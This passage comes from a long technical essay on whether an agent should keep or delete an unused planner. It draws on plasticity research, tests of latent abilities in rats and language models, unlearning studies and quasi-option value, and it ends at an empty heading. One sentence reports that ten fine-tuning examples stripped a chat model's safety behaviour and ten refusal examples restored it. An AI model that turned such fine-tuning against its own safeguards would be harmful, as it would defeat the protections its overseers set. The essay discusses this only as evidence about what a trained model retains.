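*When RL Fails after SFT* (2026) describes a problem closer to the warehouse agent's. Language models trained too long to imitate given answers become hard to improve with rewards. One remedy is to blend the model with its base model, which is possible only if someone kept it. Partial resets also depend on choosing the right part. According to *The Kinetics of Training* (2026), resetting the components that determine where a small language model directs its attention restored learning in all six runs, while resetting the components that carry the content restored it in none. Six runs on one small model are weak evidence. An agent without a planner may also have trouble choosing which part to reset.

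An agent's current performance, even a perfect delivery record, doesn't show how quickly it will relearn. *Prior Action Control Causally Alters Language-Model Plasticity* (2026) compares copies of one model that received the same rewards. For some copies the rewards depended on their own answers, and those copies later learned a new task faster. The operator can find out how quickly an agent learns by training a copy on something new and timing it, as Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues did.

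### Deriving a planner from what remains

The agent's remaining behaviour may contain enough information to reconstruct part of the planner. A theorem by Richens and colleagues covers the best case, where the agent is competent at many multi-step goals and its choices between goals reveal its model of the world.

Suppose an outsider wants to know how likely a cart is to pass through a junction without waiting. The outsider tells the agent to send carts through 25 times and lets it aim for either at most $k$ clear passages or more than $k$. A competent agent aims for whichever is more likely. If the true chance is 0.8, the agent prefers "more than $k$" when $k$ is 19 and "at most $k$" when $k$ is 20. Because the agent switches at 20, the outsider estimates the chance as 20/25, or 0.8.

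The proof needs only a small set of such goals, so the agent doesn't have to be good at everything. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* extends the result to agents that choose partly at random, though with less precision. For an event with a probability of one half, and an agent as successful as possible at goals with 51 sub-goals, the error bound rises from 0.1 to about 0.18.

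Narrow rules come with no such guarantee. The rule for aisle 12 sends carts north, which would be right whether the southern route took one minute longer or thirty. The rule records which route was best, but not by how much or which came second, and the agent needs that information when the north corridor closes. The rule also can't be given the goal of 20 clear passages, because it doesn't take goals as an input. Richens and colleagues' proof about agents that look only one step ahead uses the same idea, with an agent whose behaviour is optimal whatever the probability in question is.

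Even a broadly competent agent may know little about rare events. If a junction has a 1 in 100 chance of being blocked, the original theorem with 51 sub-goals guarantees an error of at most 0.02, which is twice the true probability, so the agent might treat the junction as never blocked and still stay within that bound. The theorem also assumes that the environment's probabilities stay fixed, so the recovered model describes the warehouse as it was before the change. Richens and colleagues add that adapting to a new environment requires strictly more knowledge than pursuing new goals in the old one, because the agent must know what causes what. Deriving a model from the agent is therefore more promising when management changes the goal than when it moves the shelves.

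A planner needs search and evaluation as well as a model, so recovering the model is not enough to restore it. Richens and colleagues similarly note that their theorem shows that the policy contains a model, not that the agent uses it to plan. For a small warehouse, the missing parts are easy to supply because route-finding algorithms are short and well known, and management can state the goal.

### Having an outsider rebuild it

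A human designer, or another agent that can still plan, can build a new planner without relying on the old agent's abilities. This is already normal for trained networks. According to Dohare and colleagues, the most common way to incorporate a large amount of new data is to discard the old network and train a new one on the old and new data together. They note that each retraining of a large language model may cost millions of dollars.

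The outsider needs the old training data or a way to collect more, a description of what the planner did, and tests to show that the new planner works. The operator can keep all of these after deleting the planner, which makes the deletion easier to undo. A designer who remembers how the planner worked is also useful, but may have left by the time the corridor closes.

### The circularity problem

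An agent without outside help may need a planner to get its planner back. This circularity problem starts with noticing that the rules have failed. If a planner predicts a four-minute trip and the trip takes ten, the agent will notice the difference. The warehouse rules make no predictions, so the agent has nothing to compare with the ten minutes.

Even if the agent notices, designing a replacement means working out how different designs would behave, which is itself a form of planning. To check the result, the agent has to either predict how the new planner would handle unfamiliar situations or try it on real deliveries and accept the mistakes.

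Restoring the planner may still be possible, since reinforcement learning can produce planning in a network that began without any, as the Sokoban example shows. But trial and error is slow and involves many mistakes, and the agent would be relying on it just when its rules are already failing.

The problem disappears if somebody has done the thinking in advance, because a fixed routine that loads a saved planner when deliveries run late needs no foresight from the agent. *What Can Grokking Teach Us About Learning Under Nonstationarity?* (Lyle, Sokar and colleagues, 2025) proposes a trigger of this kind for learning. The method makes a network more open to change by raising its effective learning rate, the size of its updates relative to the size of its weights. It can do this on a fixed schedule or when a statistical test called CUSUM detects an increase in errors. CUSUM adds up how far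 the errors exceed their usual level and triggers the change when the total passes a limit. For the warehouse, the same test could add up excess minutes per trip.

A fixed routine detects only the failures that its designer chose to measure. If management decides that battery power matters more than speed, delivery times stay normal, so the alarm doesn't go off. The routine also needs a saved copy of the planner to load. If the planner was truly deleted, the routine can start relearning but can't supply the planner itself.

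An outside designer who is paying attention also removes the circularity, because the designer's ability to plan doesn't depend on the agent's. An agent that has kept another general planner is in a similar position, even if that planner is too slow for routing carts. The problem is worst for an agent that has deleted its only planner and has no one who can help in time.

### What goes into the restoration cost

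In the simplest case, the restoration cost is

$$D=W+\ell\,T$$

where $W$ is the cost of the work, $\ell$ is the daily loss from having no planner, and $T$ is the number of days until the new planner works.

Suppose the work for the warehouse comes to 1,200 units: 700 for design and programming, 300 for data and a new map, and 200 for testing. The closed corridor affects 15 trips a day, and a planner would improve each by 4 units on average, so the daily loss is 60 units. If the rebuild takes 30 days, the losses come to 1,800 units and $D$ is 3,000, more than half of it from delay. Halving the time would save 900 units, so it would be worth paying a faster team up to that much extra.

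The days before anyone notices the problem don't belong in $D$. A stored planner would also sit unused until then, so deletion doesn't cause the losses on those days.

The operator can also choose not to rebuild. If the corridor reopens after 10 days, managing without a planner costs 600 units, much less than the 3,000 needed to rebuild it. At that rate, rebuilding is worthwhile only if the change lasts more than 50 days. The figure of 3,000 therefore applies to lasting changes, such as a new layout.

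A deadline can make the cost much higher. Suppose a customer cancels a contract worth 20,000 units after a week of late deliveries. A 30-day rebuild would lose the contract and cost 23,000 units in all, while a saved copy that loads in a day would keep it. Failed attempts also raise the cost. If only two in three rebuilds succeeded, and each failure took as much time and money as a success, the average cost of rebuilding would rise from 3,000 to 4,500 units.

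When there are several ways to restore planning, $D$ is the cost of the cheapest one that would work in time. The operator can estimate $D$ before deleting anything by blocking access to the planner in a test system and asking a team to restore planning without it. This would measure the work and the delay, but the operator would still have to guess the daily loss, which depends on what change eventually occurs.

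## Testing whether an unused planner is stored or erased

If the warehouse planner is a file on a disk, the operator can load it and see whether it works. But the planner and the rules might instead share one trained network that has handled only the usual trips for two years. If the operator closes the north corridor in a simulation and the agent keeps sending carts into it, the agent may have lost the ability to plan, or it may still be able to plan but apply its rules first, and the delivery records look the same in both cases.

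To test whether the planner is still stored, a tester can give a copy of the agent a little practice at planning and measure how quickly it improves. If the planner is still there, the copy should improve much faster than an agent learning to plan from scratch. The tester can also block the rules, so that nothing competes with the planner, and see whether the agent plans without any practice. The tester discards the copy afterwards, since the aim is only to measure what the network retains.

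A simple score for the first method is the share of practice that the old agent saves:

$$S=1-\frac{n_{\text{old}}}{n_{\text{new}}}$$

Here $n_{\text{old}}$ is the number of practice trips the former planner needs to reach some standard, and $n_{\text{new}}$ is the number needed by an agent that never planned. If the former planner needs 200 trips and the other agent 2,000, $S$ is 0.9. If both need 2,000, $S$ is zero and there is no sign of a stored planner. The score can be negative, for instance if the old network has also lost plasticity.

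### Telling recovery from fresh learning

Fast improvement alone is weak evidence that the planner was stored, because a capable network can quickly learn an easy task it never knew. The tester therefore needs to compare the agent with a second one that has the same design and general training but never learned to plan. A randomly initialised network is a poor substitute because it would also have to learn what corridors and carts do, which would make the old agent's recovery look more impressive than it is.

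The test trips should differ from the practice trips, or the agent could answer from memory. Learning should be off during the test so that the agent can't pick up the right route from the results. If the tester blocks the rules or alters the network, another copy of the agent should get a random alteration of the same size, since any disturbance might change behaviour. The tester also has to show that the agent had stopped planning before the test, which has proved surprisingly hard to show in people.

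### Bringing back planning in rats

To compare planning with habit, researchers check whether a rat keeps pressing a lever after its food has lost its value, a test called outcome devaluation. They can devalue the food by pairing it with illness or by letting the rat eat its fill beforehand.

*Investigating habits* describes an early version by Adams, in which the animals returned to the lever but received no food during the test. If pressing had still produced food, they could have learned to stop by tasting it, without predicting anything. A tester could run a similar test in the warehouse by telling the agent that battery power now matters more than speed, turning off learning, and recording the first route it chooses.

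Outcome devaluation can show that an animal is acting from habit, but not whether it could still plan. Before 2003, researchers had trained rats after destroying one of two neighbouring parts of their prefrontal cortex. Rats without the prelimbic part ignored the value of the food reward even after short training, as if they couldn't plan at all. Rats without the infralimbic part still responded to its value after about 500 rewards, by which time healthy rats had formed a habit. So healthy overtrained rats behaved like rats that had apparently never been able to plan. The infralimbic result was also ambiguous, because rats without that part might never form habits.

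In *Inactivation of the infralimbic prefrontal cortex reinstates goal-directed responding in overtrained rats*, Coutureau and Killcross (2003) trained rats with an intact infralimbic cortex until pressing a lever was a habit, then used a drug to inactivate the region temporarily before a devaluation test. Control rats kept pressing even though the food had lost its value, while rats with the region inactivated pressed less. These rats had no chance to relearn planning between the drug and the test, so the ability must have survived the overtraining.

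Later experiments support this with more precise interventions. Barker, Glen and colleagues (2018), in *Habitual Behavior Is Mediated by a Shift in Response-Outcome Encoding*, inhibited the infralimbic cortex of mice only as they pressed, which restored their sensitivity to changes in the relation between pressing and reward. *Goal-directed actions and habits in head-fixed mice* reports a similar recovery from inhibiting the dorsolateral striatum instead. Control mice in that experiment received the same drug but lacked the artificial receptor it acts on, which rules out a general effect of the drug.

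However, the infralimbic cortex does more than suppress planning, and it may help to switch between goal-directed and habitual control. In *The Role Of Infralimbic Cortex In Switching Between An Instrumental Behavior's Status*, rats learned a response that was goal-directed in one setting and habitual in another. Inactivating the region made the goal-directed response habitual. This complicates the explanation of the 2003 result but not the conclusion that an unused planner is stored, because an animal can switch to planning only if it can still plan.

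Planning can also return without any drug. *Context, attention, and the switch between habit and goal-direction in behavior* describes an experiment in which Bouton and colleagues trained rats extensively to press a lever for either grain or sugar pellets. Half the rats then had one session where the lever unexpectedly produced the other food. When the experimenters devalued the original food, these rats pressed less, while the others kept pressing. Fresh learning is unlikely to explain the difference, because the surprise session gave the rats no further practice at earning the original food.

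### When practice fails to produce a habit

An experiment can show that planning has returned only if planning had first stopped. De Wit, Kindt and colleagues (2018), in *Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits*, reported five failed attempts to induce habits in people. People may keep planning even after a lot of practice, or the tests may miss their habits. Another kind of test changes the task so that responding prevents the reward, and a person acting from habit should keep responding anyway. Molinero, Martínez-López and colleagues (2025), in *The degraded contingency test fails to detect habit induction in humans*, found that this test didn't reveal habits either.

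Longer training did make people less sensitive to devaluation in at least one experiment, a mobile app game described in *A novel free-operant framework enables experimental habit induction in humans*. But the more engaged players were more likely to keep acting on their goals, even though they had received more training and more rewards.

Rats don't always form habits. In *Maintained goal-directed control with overtraining on ratio schedules*, Garr, Padovan-Hernandez and colleagues (2021) rewarded rats according to how many times they pressed a lever, and the rats' sensitivity to the food's value appeared to grow with training. An operator therefore can't assume that an agent has stopped using its planner after two years of routine trips. It may still be planning some of them, in which case a fast "recovery" wouldn't show that an unused planner had been stored.

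### Fine-tuning as a layer over old abilities

Fine-tuning means training an already trained network further, usually on a narrower task. Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2023) proposed in *Mechanistically Analyzing the Effects of Fine-Tuning on Procedurally Defined Tasks* that fine-tuning rarely changes a network's underlying abilities much, and that the network usually learns a thin "wrapper" on top of them.

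In their main experiment, Jain and colleagues trained a small language model to count how often a given letter occurred in a string. They then fine-tuned it to count only the letter b, in some cases using strings that always contained one more b than a. A model that had rarely practised b could find the answer by counting a's, as before, and adding one. Models fine-tuned this way became bad at reporting the number of a's. But after gentle fine-tuning, removing just 5 to 15 neurons restored this ability, and a simple classifier could still read the number of a's from the model's internal activity.

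Retraining gave less striking results. Models that had rarely practised counting b's needed about 3,000 steps to count a's perfectly again, only about a third fewer than the roughly 4,500 needed by the control, which had learned to count b's but never a's. Models that had practised counting b's often before fine-tuning recovered within 100 to 1,000 steps. A tester who used only retraining could underestimate how much of the old ability remained.

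Jain and colleagues also fine-tuned models that wrote children's stories to stop using plot twists. Only two of the six versions of fine-tuning they tried reduced the share of stories with a twist to 12%, the same as a control model that had never trained on twists. When they retrained the models to write twists, these two and the control scored as follows.

| Steps of retraining | Two models that had stopped using twists | Model that had never trained on twists |
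|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12% and 12% | 12% |
| 30 | 56% and 44% | 31% |
| 300 | 69% and 81% | 44% |
| 3,000 | 75% and 81% | 81% |

The old ability shows clearly only in the early rounds of retraining. By 3,000 steps the control has caught up, so a tester who looked only at the end would conclude that nothing had survived. The other four versions still used twists in 31% to 69% of stories before retraining began, so they are much less useful for testing recovery.

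### Forgetting that retraining reverses

In *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models*, Zheng, Cai and colleagues (2025) trained a language model on invented biographies of 100,000 people, then taught it to answer questions about them. When they then trained it on 20,000 new people, its accuracy on the old questions fell from nearly 100% to about 10% within 150 steps. It seemed implausible that the model could lose so much knowledge so quickly.

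To check, Zheng and colleagues took copies of the model at various points, retrained each on half of the old questions, and tested it on the other half. The retraining couldn't teach the model the test answers, because one invented person's birthday doesn't reveal another's. Accuracy on the test half was still nearly 100% for copies from the first 150 steps, and 96% for copies from the end of the new training. The model had kept almost all the facts but lost the ability to use them in answers, which Zheng and colleagues call spurious forgetting.

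Safety training provides another example. Ten training examples designed to make a chat model completely obedient reduced its safety score from 100% to 0%, and ten examples of refusing harmful requests restored it to about 99%. This is weaker evidence of storage, because ten examples might also be enough to teach refusal to a model that had never learned it. The experiment would need such a model as a control.

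Forgetting isn't always so easy to reverse. *Unlearning Isn't Deletion* (Xu, Yue and colleagues, 2026) studies methods for removing the influence of particular texts from a trained model and classifies the results by two measures. The model's performance is $E_0$ at the start, $E_u$ after the removal and $E_r$ after retraining. The first measure is the initial damage, $E_0-E_u$. If it is large on both the targeted texts and the texts the model should retain, the forgetting is "catastrophic". The second is the damage that remains on the targeted texts after retraining, $E_0-E_r$. If it is close to zero, the forgetting is reversible.

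One set of experiments applied 100 successive removals to a model with 6 billion parameters, using different learning rates, which control the size of each change. The experiments then briefly retrained the model on the targeted texts. The model's initial accuracy was 78.9% on these texts and 65.5% on the texts it should retain.

| Learning rate | Targeted texts: after removal → after retraining | Retained texts: after removal → after retraining | Internal change before retraining |
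|---|---|---|---|
| 0.000003 | 16.8% → 80.8% | 14.4% → 65.2% | 9.6 |
| 0.000005 | 9.1% → 80.0% | 6.2% → 65.0% | 11.5 |
| 0.00003 | 0.0% → 2.1% | 0.0% → 1.8% | 133.2 |

All three models performed terribly after the removals, but two recovered completely. The last column shows how far the network's internal representations moved on average, where zero means no change. This distance distinguished the model that would not recover before any retraining was done, so a tester could use a similar measure as an early warning. The threshold would depend on the network.

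Some of the recovery on the targeted texts may be new learning, since the model was retrained on them. The retained texts provide better evidence because they weren't part of the retraining, yet accuracy on them rose from 6.2% to 65.0% in the second model. Even so, the model may have recovered a general ability to process text more than knowledge of particular documents.

"Irreversible" here means only that a limited amount of retraining failed. With another removal method, Xu and colleagues reduced accuracy on the targeted texts to 37.8%, and retraining on half of the retained texts raised it only to 46.9%. But in their main experiments, retraining on as little as a tenth of the targeted texts restored performance, so the result can depend on which texts are used for retraining. They also found that special prompts and worked examples failed to restore abilities that retraining could. If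 the warehouse agent doesn't plan when asked, that isn't good evidence that it has lost the planner.

### An ability that depends on the label

A network may also keep an ability and use it only in some situations. In *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*, Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026) built a language model that answered multiple-choice questions as one of two characters. "Alice" correctly answered questions labelled A and refused those labelled B, while "Bob" did the reverse. At first the model chose each character about half the time.

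Barzdukas and colleagues then used reinforcement learning on questions labelled A. The model learned to be Alice almost every time, and its accuracy on those questions rose from 0.40 to 0.63. On questions labelled B, its accuracy fell from 0.40 to zero. The questions were identical apart from the label, so the model could still answer them. They conclude that the training changed which policy the model expressed but not its underlying ability.

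They designed the model to behave this way, so the experiment shows that such selection is possible, not that it is common. It also shows that the ability to answer questions survived, but not that Bob did. A direct check on Bob would be to start the model's answer with his name and see whether it goes on to answer a question labelled B.

A further experiment used a model whose behaviour depended on the year attached to a task. Training on 2025 tasks improved its performance on those tasks but not on 2026 or 2027 tasks, and further training on 2026 tasks didn't help with 2027 ones. This could mislead a tester who trains a model on one kind of task and tests it on another, because the model might treat them as separate situations. A warehouse agent, for example, might plan for rush orders but not for ordinary ones, so the tester should try both.

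### Loss of access and slow erosion

Forgetting can even partly reverse without any practice on the old material. In *When Forgetting Is Not Catastrophic*, Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026) trained a Transformer, the type of network behind most language models, on facts about two groups of invented people. Group A's answers came from one half of the possible answers, and group B's came from the other half. They then trained the network on new people whose answers all came from group B's half. Recall of group A's facts collapsed, partly recovered while the network was still training only on the new people, and then slowly declined.

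Palit and colleagues attribute this to the questions all having the same form, so that training on the new people also pushes the network's internal state for the old people towards group B's answers. This hides group A's facts but mostly preserves the differences between them. Once the network starts to learn the new people individually, the shared push interferes with this learning, and training undoes it. Small changes specific to each old fact keep accumulating and cause the slow decline.

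They tested the explanation by splitting the change in the network's scores for the possible answers into two parts:

$$z_a(t)-z_a(0)=c(t)+v_a(t)$$

Here $z_a(t)$ is the set of scores for old question $a$ after $t$ steps of new training, $c(t)$ is the average change over all group A questions of the same type, and $v_a(t)$ is whatever is specific to that question. Subtracting $c(t)$ removed the collapse and left only the slow decline. This is strong evidence that the network had kept the facts, because it involved no retraining and applying the same correction to every question of a type can't supply the individual answers.

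The same approach worked in OLMo 2 1B, a language model trained on ordinary text. When Palit and colleagues trained it on invented people, its recall of old facts collapsed and then recovered, but when they used real products and their manufacturers, recall never recovered by itself. Removing the largest single direction of change from each of the model's weight updates restored most of the old facts in the second case too, while removing a random change of the same size had no effect. A tester who only waited for the old facts to return would have wrongly concluded that the model had lost them.

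The finding about ordinary language models is based on this one model, and Palit and colleagues acknowledge that the two kinds of new facts differed in several ways. If the distinction holds up, a tester should measure both kinds of forgetting separately and more than once, because a large sudden loss may be mostly reversible and a small gradual one may be permanent. Both kinds come from further training, so neither should occur in a network that nobody is updating.

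### From stored facts to planning

These network experiments tested facts, counting, plot twists and multiple-choice questions, but none tested whether a general ability to plan survives disuse. The rat experiments come closer, because devaluation tests whether an animal acts on a predicted outcome, but pressing a lever for food involves only one or two steps.

A planner may also be more fragile than a collection of facts, because its model, search and evaluation all have to work together. A network that keeps 96% of its facts can still answer 96% of questions about them, but if a plan needs ten correct predictions in a row and each has an independent 96% chance of being right, only about 66% of plans will be correct.

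On the other hand, the rules may help preserve parts of the planner. In Jain and colleagues' experiments, an ability recovered faster when it was relevant to the task the model learned later. The warehouse rules may still use the planner's knowledge of where the corridors are, so further training on the usual trips could keep that knowledge intact. The rules don't involve searching through alternative routes, so nothing protects the planner's ability to do that.

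A test of planning also needs a different control. The facts in Zheng and colleagues' study were unrelated, so they could rule out fresh learning by testing their model on separate questions. Planning is a general procedure, so practice on some warehouse layouts should help with others even if the agent has only just learned to plan. Testing on new layouts can rule out memorisation, but distinguishing recovery from fresh learning requires a comparison with an agent that never planned.

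### An experiment on planning itself

Sokoban, the box-pushing puzzle, would suit the experiment because Bush and colleagues have already shown how to read a network's plans from its internal activations. The experimenter would take several networks that plan and train them further on easy levels that a fixed rule can solve, with a penalty for extra computation. Training would continue until the networks failed on difficult levels and no longer changed course when a route closed. If they kept planning, as Garr and colleagues' rats did, the experiment couldn't test recovery.

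The control networks would match the others in size and total training, including the same easy levels, but would never train on levels that require planning. They would still learn how walls and boxes behave. Both groups would then train on identical small sets of difficult levels, perhaps 10, 30, 100 and 300, and be tested on unseen levels after each set. Frequent early tests matter because the control networks may eventually catch up, as in the plot-twist experiment.

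Some tests should resemble outcome devaluation. For example, the experimenter could lower the value of one target, turn learning off and look at the network's first moves. This requires networks that take the value of each target as an input. A network that plans should change its moves immediately, while one that has memorised good responses should not.

In other copies, the experimenter would skip the practice and try to remove whatever is suppressing the planner. For example, they could remove the largest direction of change from each weight update, as Palit and colleagues did, and compare the result with that of a random change of the same size. If planning returned only after the targeted change, new learning couldn't explain it.

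If the former planners recovered much faster than the controls and their plans became readable again, the planner probably survived. If their scores recovered faster but their plans stayed unreadable and they didn't respond to the new target values, that would suggest the networks had kept useful knowledge about the puzzle but not the planner. If the former planners did no better than the controls and removing the changes didn't help, erasure would be more likely, although different practice material might still reveal a surviving planner.

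The operator can also use the amount of practice needed to estimate the cost of restoring the planner. Suppose the warehouse agent needs 200 practice trips to plan well again and has to make them on real deliveries, losing an average of 4 units on each. Restoring its planner would then cost 800 units, compared with 50 for loading a saved copy and 3,000 for rebuilding a deleted one.

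## Pricing the option to plan again

Storing the warehouse planner costs the operator a little every day, even if it is never needed, but deleting it risks an expensive rebuild. The better choice depends largely on how often changes occur that the rules can't handle.

### The rule for storing or deleting

Suppose one operator stores the planner until the first such change and another deletes it today. When the change comes, the first operator reactivates the planner at a cost $A$ of 50 units, and the second restores it at a cost $D$ of 3,000. Both are then in the same position, so any later costs cancel out and the comparison only has to cover the time up to the first change.

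On each day before the change, storage costs $k$, or 1 unit. There is also a chance $\lambda$ that the change comes that day, and then the stored copy saves $D-A$. The average gain from a day's storage is therefore

$$\lambda(D-A)-k=0.001\times(3{,}000-50)-1=2.95-1=1.95$$

Later days count for less. The change may already have come by day $t$, and the chance that it hasn't is $e^{-\lambda t}$. The operator may also care less about distant costs, so that with a discount rate of $r$ a unit on day $t$ is worth $e^{-rt}$ units today. Adding up the gains over all days gives the advantage of storing over deleting:

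$$\int_0^\infty e^{-(\lambda+r)t}\,[\lambda(D-A)-k]\,dt=\frac{\lambda(D-A)-k}{\lambda+r}$$

If $r$ is 0.001 a day, storing beats deleting by 1.95 ÷ 0.002 = 975 units. This discount rate is steep, since a unit a year from now counts for 0.69 of a unit today. But the rate can include the chance that the owners close the warehouse or replace the agent, and a chance of 1 in 1,000 per day would account for all of it.

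The discount rate changes the size of the advantage but not its sign. The operator should store the planner if $\lambda(D-A)$ exceeds $k$. In the warehouse, the two are equal when $\lambda$ is 1 in 2,950, so storing the planner is worthwhile if a relevant change happens more often than about once in eight years.

The restoration cost matters just as much. It is only 800 units for the agent whose shared network recovers the ability to plan after 200 practice trips. A separate copy would then save 0.001 × 750 = 0.75 units a day, less than the 1 unit a day it costs to store, and the operator would lose 125 units in total by keeping it. Testing what the network retains can therefore determine whether a backup is worth paying for.

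The 975 units are an option value, net of storage. The stored planner does no work, and the option is worth having even if the operator learns nothing, just as fire insurance can be worth buying for someone who will never know more about the risk of fire.

### Why waiting for information has a value

This rule assumes that the operator knows the change rate and makes one permanent decision. An operator who is unsure can also store the planner for now and decide later with better information, which isn't possible after deleting it.

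Environmental economists worked out what this difference is worth. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, and Claude Henry, in a paper of the same year, considered decisions such as whether to develop wild land when development is irreversible and the future value of the wild land is uncertain. The usual method was to replace each uncertain benefit with its expected value and develop the land if development was then worth more. Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, concedes that this may seem irrational but says that generations of analysts, himself included, have done it.

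Comparing expected values as if the owner must develop the land now or never leaves out the advantage of waiting, so it favours development too much. If the land is still wild when better information arrives, its owner can use that information to decide whether to develop or preserve it, whereas an owner who has already developed the land can't act on it.

In *What's the Option?*, Traeger (2013) gives the example of an irreversible project that costs 1 and has an even chance of paying 2 or nothing, so its expected gain is zero. Someone who waits one period learns the payoff and invests only if it is 2, gaining 1 half the time. If the delay reduces the value of that gain by a tenth, waiting is worth 0.45.

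Waiting isn't always right, though. If the good payoff is 4, investing now is worth 1 on average. Waiting is worth 1.5 before allowing for the delay, so investing now is better if the delay takes away more than a third of that value. As Fisher and Hanemann (1985) point out in *Quasi-Option Value*, Arrow and Fisher regarded irreversibility as a reduction in an action's benefits, to be weighed against the costs as usual, and denied that it rules the action out.

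Hanemann (1989), in *Information and the concept of option value*, analysed the advantage that Arrow, Fisher and Henry had identified. In his notation, $\hat V(0)$ is the value of holding off for now if the decision-maker will learn more before choosing again, and $V^*(0)$ is the value of holding off without learning more. The quasi-option value is the difference:

$$\mathrm{QOV}=\hat V(0)-V^*(0)$$

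In a model with two periods, this becomes

$$\mathrm{QOV}=\mathbb{E}\big[\max\{B(0,\theta),B(1,\theta)\}\big]-\max\big\{\mathbb{E}[B(0,\theta)],\,\mathbb{E}[B(1,\theta)]\big\}$$

Here $\theta$ is whatever the owner doesn't yet know, and $B(0,\theta)$ and $B(1,\theta)$ are the later benefits of preserving and of developing. The first term is the average benefit if the owner learns $\theta$ before choosing and picks the better option in each case, and the second is the average benefit if the owner chooses without knowing $\theta$ and picks the option that is better on average. Choosing case by case can't do worse on average than making the same choice in every case, so the quasi-option value is never negative, even if the owner is indifferent to risk.

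The option value can be large even if the irreversible step looks much better on average. In *Option Value*, Fisher and Hanemann (1989) gave a partly hypothetical example of a wild relative of corn in the mountains of Jalisco, Mexico, which breeders might use to produce a perennial crop. The expected future benefit was $3.1 billion from developing the land and only $0.76 billion from preserving it. But if preservation led to a successful new crop, it could be worth up to $6.8 billion. The quasi-option value was $328 million, so immediate development was justified only if its first-period benefits exceeded those of preservation by at least that much.

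People seem to commit themselves less today when they expect to learn more later, as the theory recommends. In *Experimental Evidence on the Irreversibility Effect*, Rauchs and Willinger (1996) had subjects choose a portfolio and then make an investment decision, and found strong support for Henry's prediction of this effect.

### A hundred days of storage

Deleting the warehouse's planner is the irreversible step. Suppose the operator doesn't know whether the layout will ever change. There is a 0.3 chance that relevant changes come at a rate of 1 in 1,000 per day, and a 0.7 chance that they never come. On day 100 the owners will publish a long-term plan that shows which is true. The discount rate is still 0.001 a day, and all values are relative to deleting the planner today.

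If the operator stores the planner for ever, the result is 975 units in a warehouse that changes, as before. In one that never changes, the operator pays 1 unit a day for nothing, a loss of 1 ÷ 0.001 = 1,000 units after discounting. The average is

$$0.3\times975-0.7\times1{,}000=-407.5$$

The operator could instead store the planner for 100 days and then delete it without looking at the plan. In a changing warehouse, this gives up whatever part of the 975 units comes after day 100. The chance that no change has come by then is $e^{-0.1}$, and discounting reduces later gains by another factor of $e^{-0.1}$, so the lost part is $e^{-0.2}$, or about 0.819 of the total. The first 100 days are therefore worth 975 × (1 − 0.819) = 176.7 units. In a warehouse that never changes, 100 days of storage cost 1,000 × (1 − $e^{-0.1}$) = 95.2 units. The average is

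$$0.3\times176.7-0.7\times95.2=-13.6$$

So far, deletion looks best. But if the operator reads the plan on day 100, the planner stays in storage in a changing warehouse and is deleted only in an unchanging one. The operator then gets the full 975 units in the good case and loses only 95.2 in the bad one:

$$0.3\times975-0.7\times95.2=+225.9$$

| What the operator does | Warehouse changes (0.3) | Never changes (0.7) | Average |
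|---|---|---|---|
| Delete today | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Store for ever | 975 | −1,000 | −407.5 |
| Store for 100 days, then delete | 176.7 | −95.2 | −13.6 |
| Store for 100 days, then decide | 975 | −95.2 | 225.9 |

The quasi-option value is 225.9 − (−13.6) = 239.5 units. The same figure comes from 0.3 × 0.819 × 975, which is what an operator would lose by deleting a planner on day 100 in a warehouse that turns out to need it.

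Waiting for the plan works because it limits the loss from storing a useless planner. With these numbers, waiting is worthwhile if the chance of a changing warehouse is above 0.09, while storing the planner forever is worthwhile only if that chance is above 0.51. At a chance of 0.3, it is worth waiting up to 541 days for the plan.

### Using the figure correctly

Deleting the planner is 407.5 units better than storing it for ever. Traeger shows that this figure should be compared with the quasi-option value of 239.5 plus what he calls the simple option value, which is the value of being able to stop paying for storage on day 100 even without any news. The simple option value is −13.6 − (−407.5) = 393.9 units, so the two add up to 633.4, which exceeds 407.5 by the same 225.9 as before. An operator who compared only the quasi-option value with 407.5 would wrongly delete the planner.

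Arrow and Fisher's correction was to treat the quasi-option value as a tax on the irreversible step. An operator who ignores the plan compares −13.6 for storing the planner with 0 for deleting it. A tax of 239.5 on deletion changes the 0 to −239.5, so the operator stores the planner. An operator who has already worked out the value of deciding on day 100 shouldn't add the tax, because that value, 225.9, already includes the benefit of learning. Fisher and Hanemann (1985) agree with the economist A. Myrick Freeman that the quasi-option value is a result of a proper decision analysis, not a separate benefit to feed into it.

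The figure also differs from what the operator should pay for the plan. Without the plan, the operator would delete the planner today and get 0, so the promise of the plan on day 100 is worth at most 225.9 units. An operator already committed to 100 days of storage would pay up to 239.5. Fisher and Hanemann therefore describe the quasi-option value as a conditional value of information, which is never smaller than the unconditional value.

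In finance, the value of postponing an investment usually means something closer to the 225.9 figure. Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck popularised this version. Fisher argued in 1997 that the two concepts were equivalent, but Traeger, building on work by Mensink and Requate, shows that they coincide only in some cases. In the warehouse they differ by the 13.6 units lost by waiting without learning anything.

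### Where the information comes from

The 239.5 units depend on the owners publishing their plan. Without a published plan, the operator can still watch the warehouse, but learns little from days without a change. After 100 such days, the chance that the warehouse is the kind that changes has fallen only from 0.30 to 0.28.

An operator who can only watch for changes should delete the planner at once. With a 0.3 probability that the environment can change, and a daily change rate of 0.001 if it can, a day's storage saves 0.3 × 2.95 = 0.885 units on average and costs 1. Each day without a change lowers that probability and therefore the expected saving. If the probability started at 0.4, the first day's storage would save 1.18 units on average. The operator should then keep the planner and delete it if no change has occurred after 262 days, when the probability has fallen to 0.34. This would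 gain about 21 units, whereas storing the planner for ever would lose 210. An average change rate is therefore enough to decide whether to store the planner today, but not whether to store it for ever.

A published plan could also be wrong. If it were right 55% of the time, a prediction of changes would raise the chance that the warehouse will change only to 0.32. That is still below the 0.34 threshold for keeping the planner, so the operator would delete the planner whatever the plan predicted, and waiting for the plan would waste 13.6 units. The plan has to be right about 65% of the time to be worth waiting for.

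Arrow and Fisher assumed that information arrives whether or not anyone takes the irreversible step. Freeman pointed out that taking that step is sometimes the only way to learn. Fisher and Hanemann's example is oil off the California coast, where a company may have to drill to find out whether there is enough to sell. They accept that this strengthens the case for at least some drilling.

The operator could learn what a rebuild costs by deleting the planner, but could also learn this from a trial with the planner blocked. Neither would show whether the layout will change.

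### Whether better information always favours flexibility

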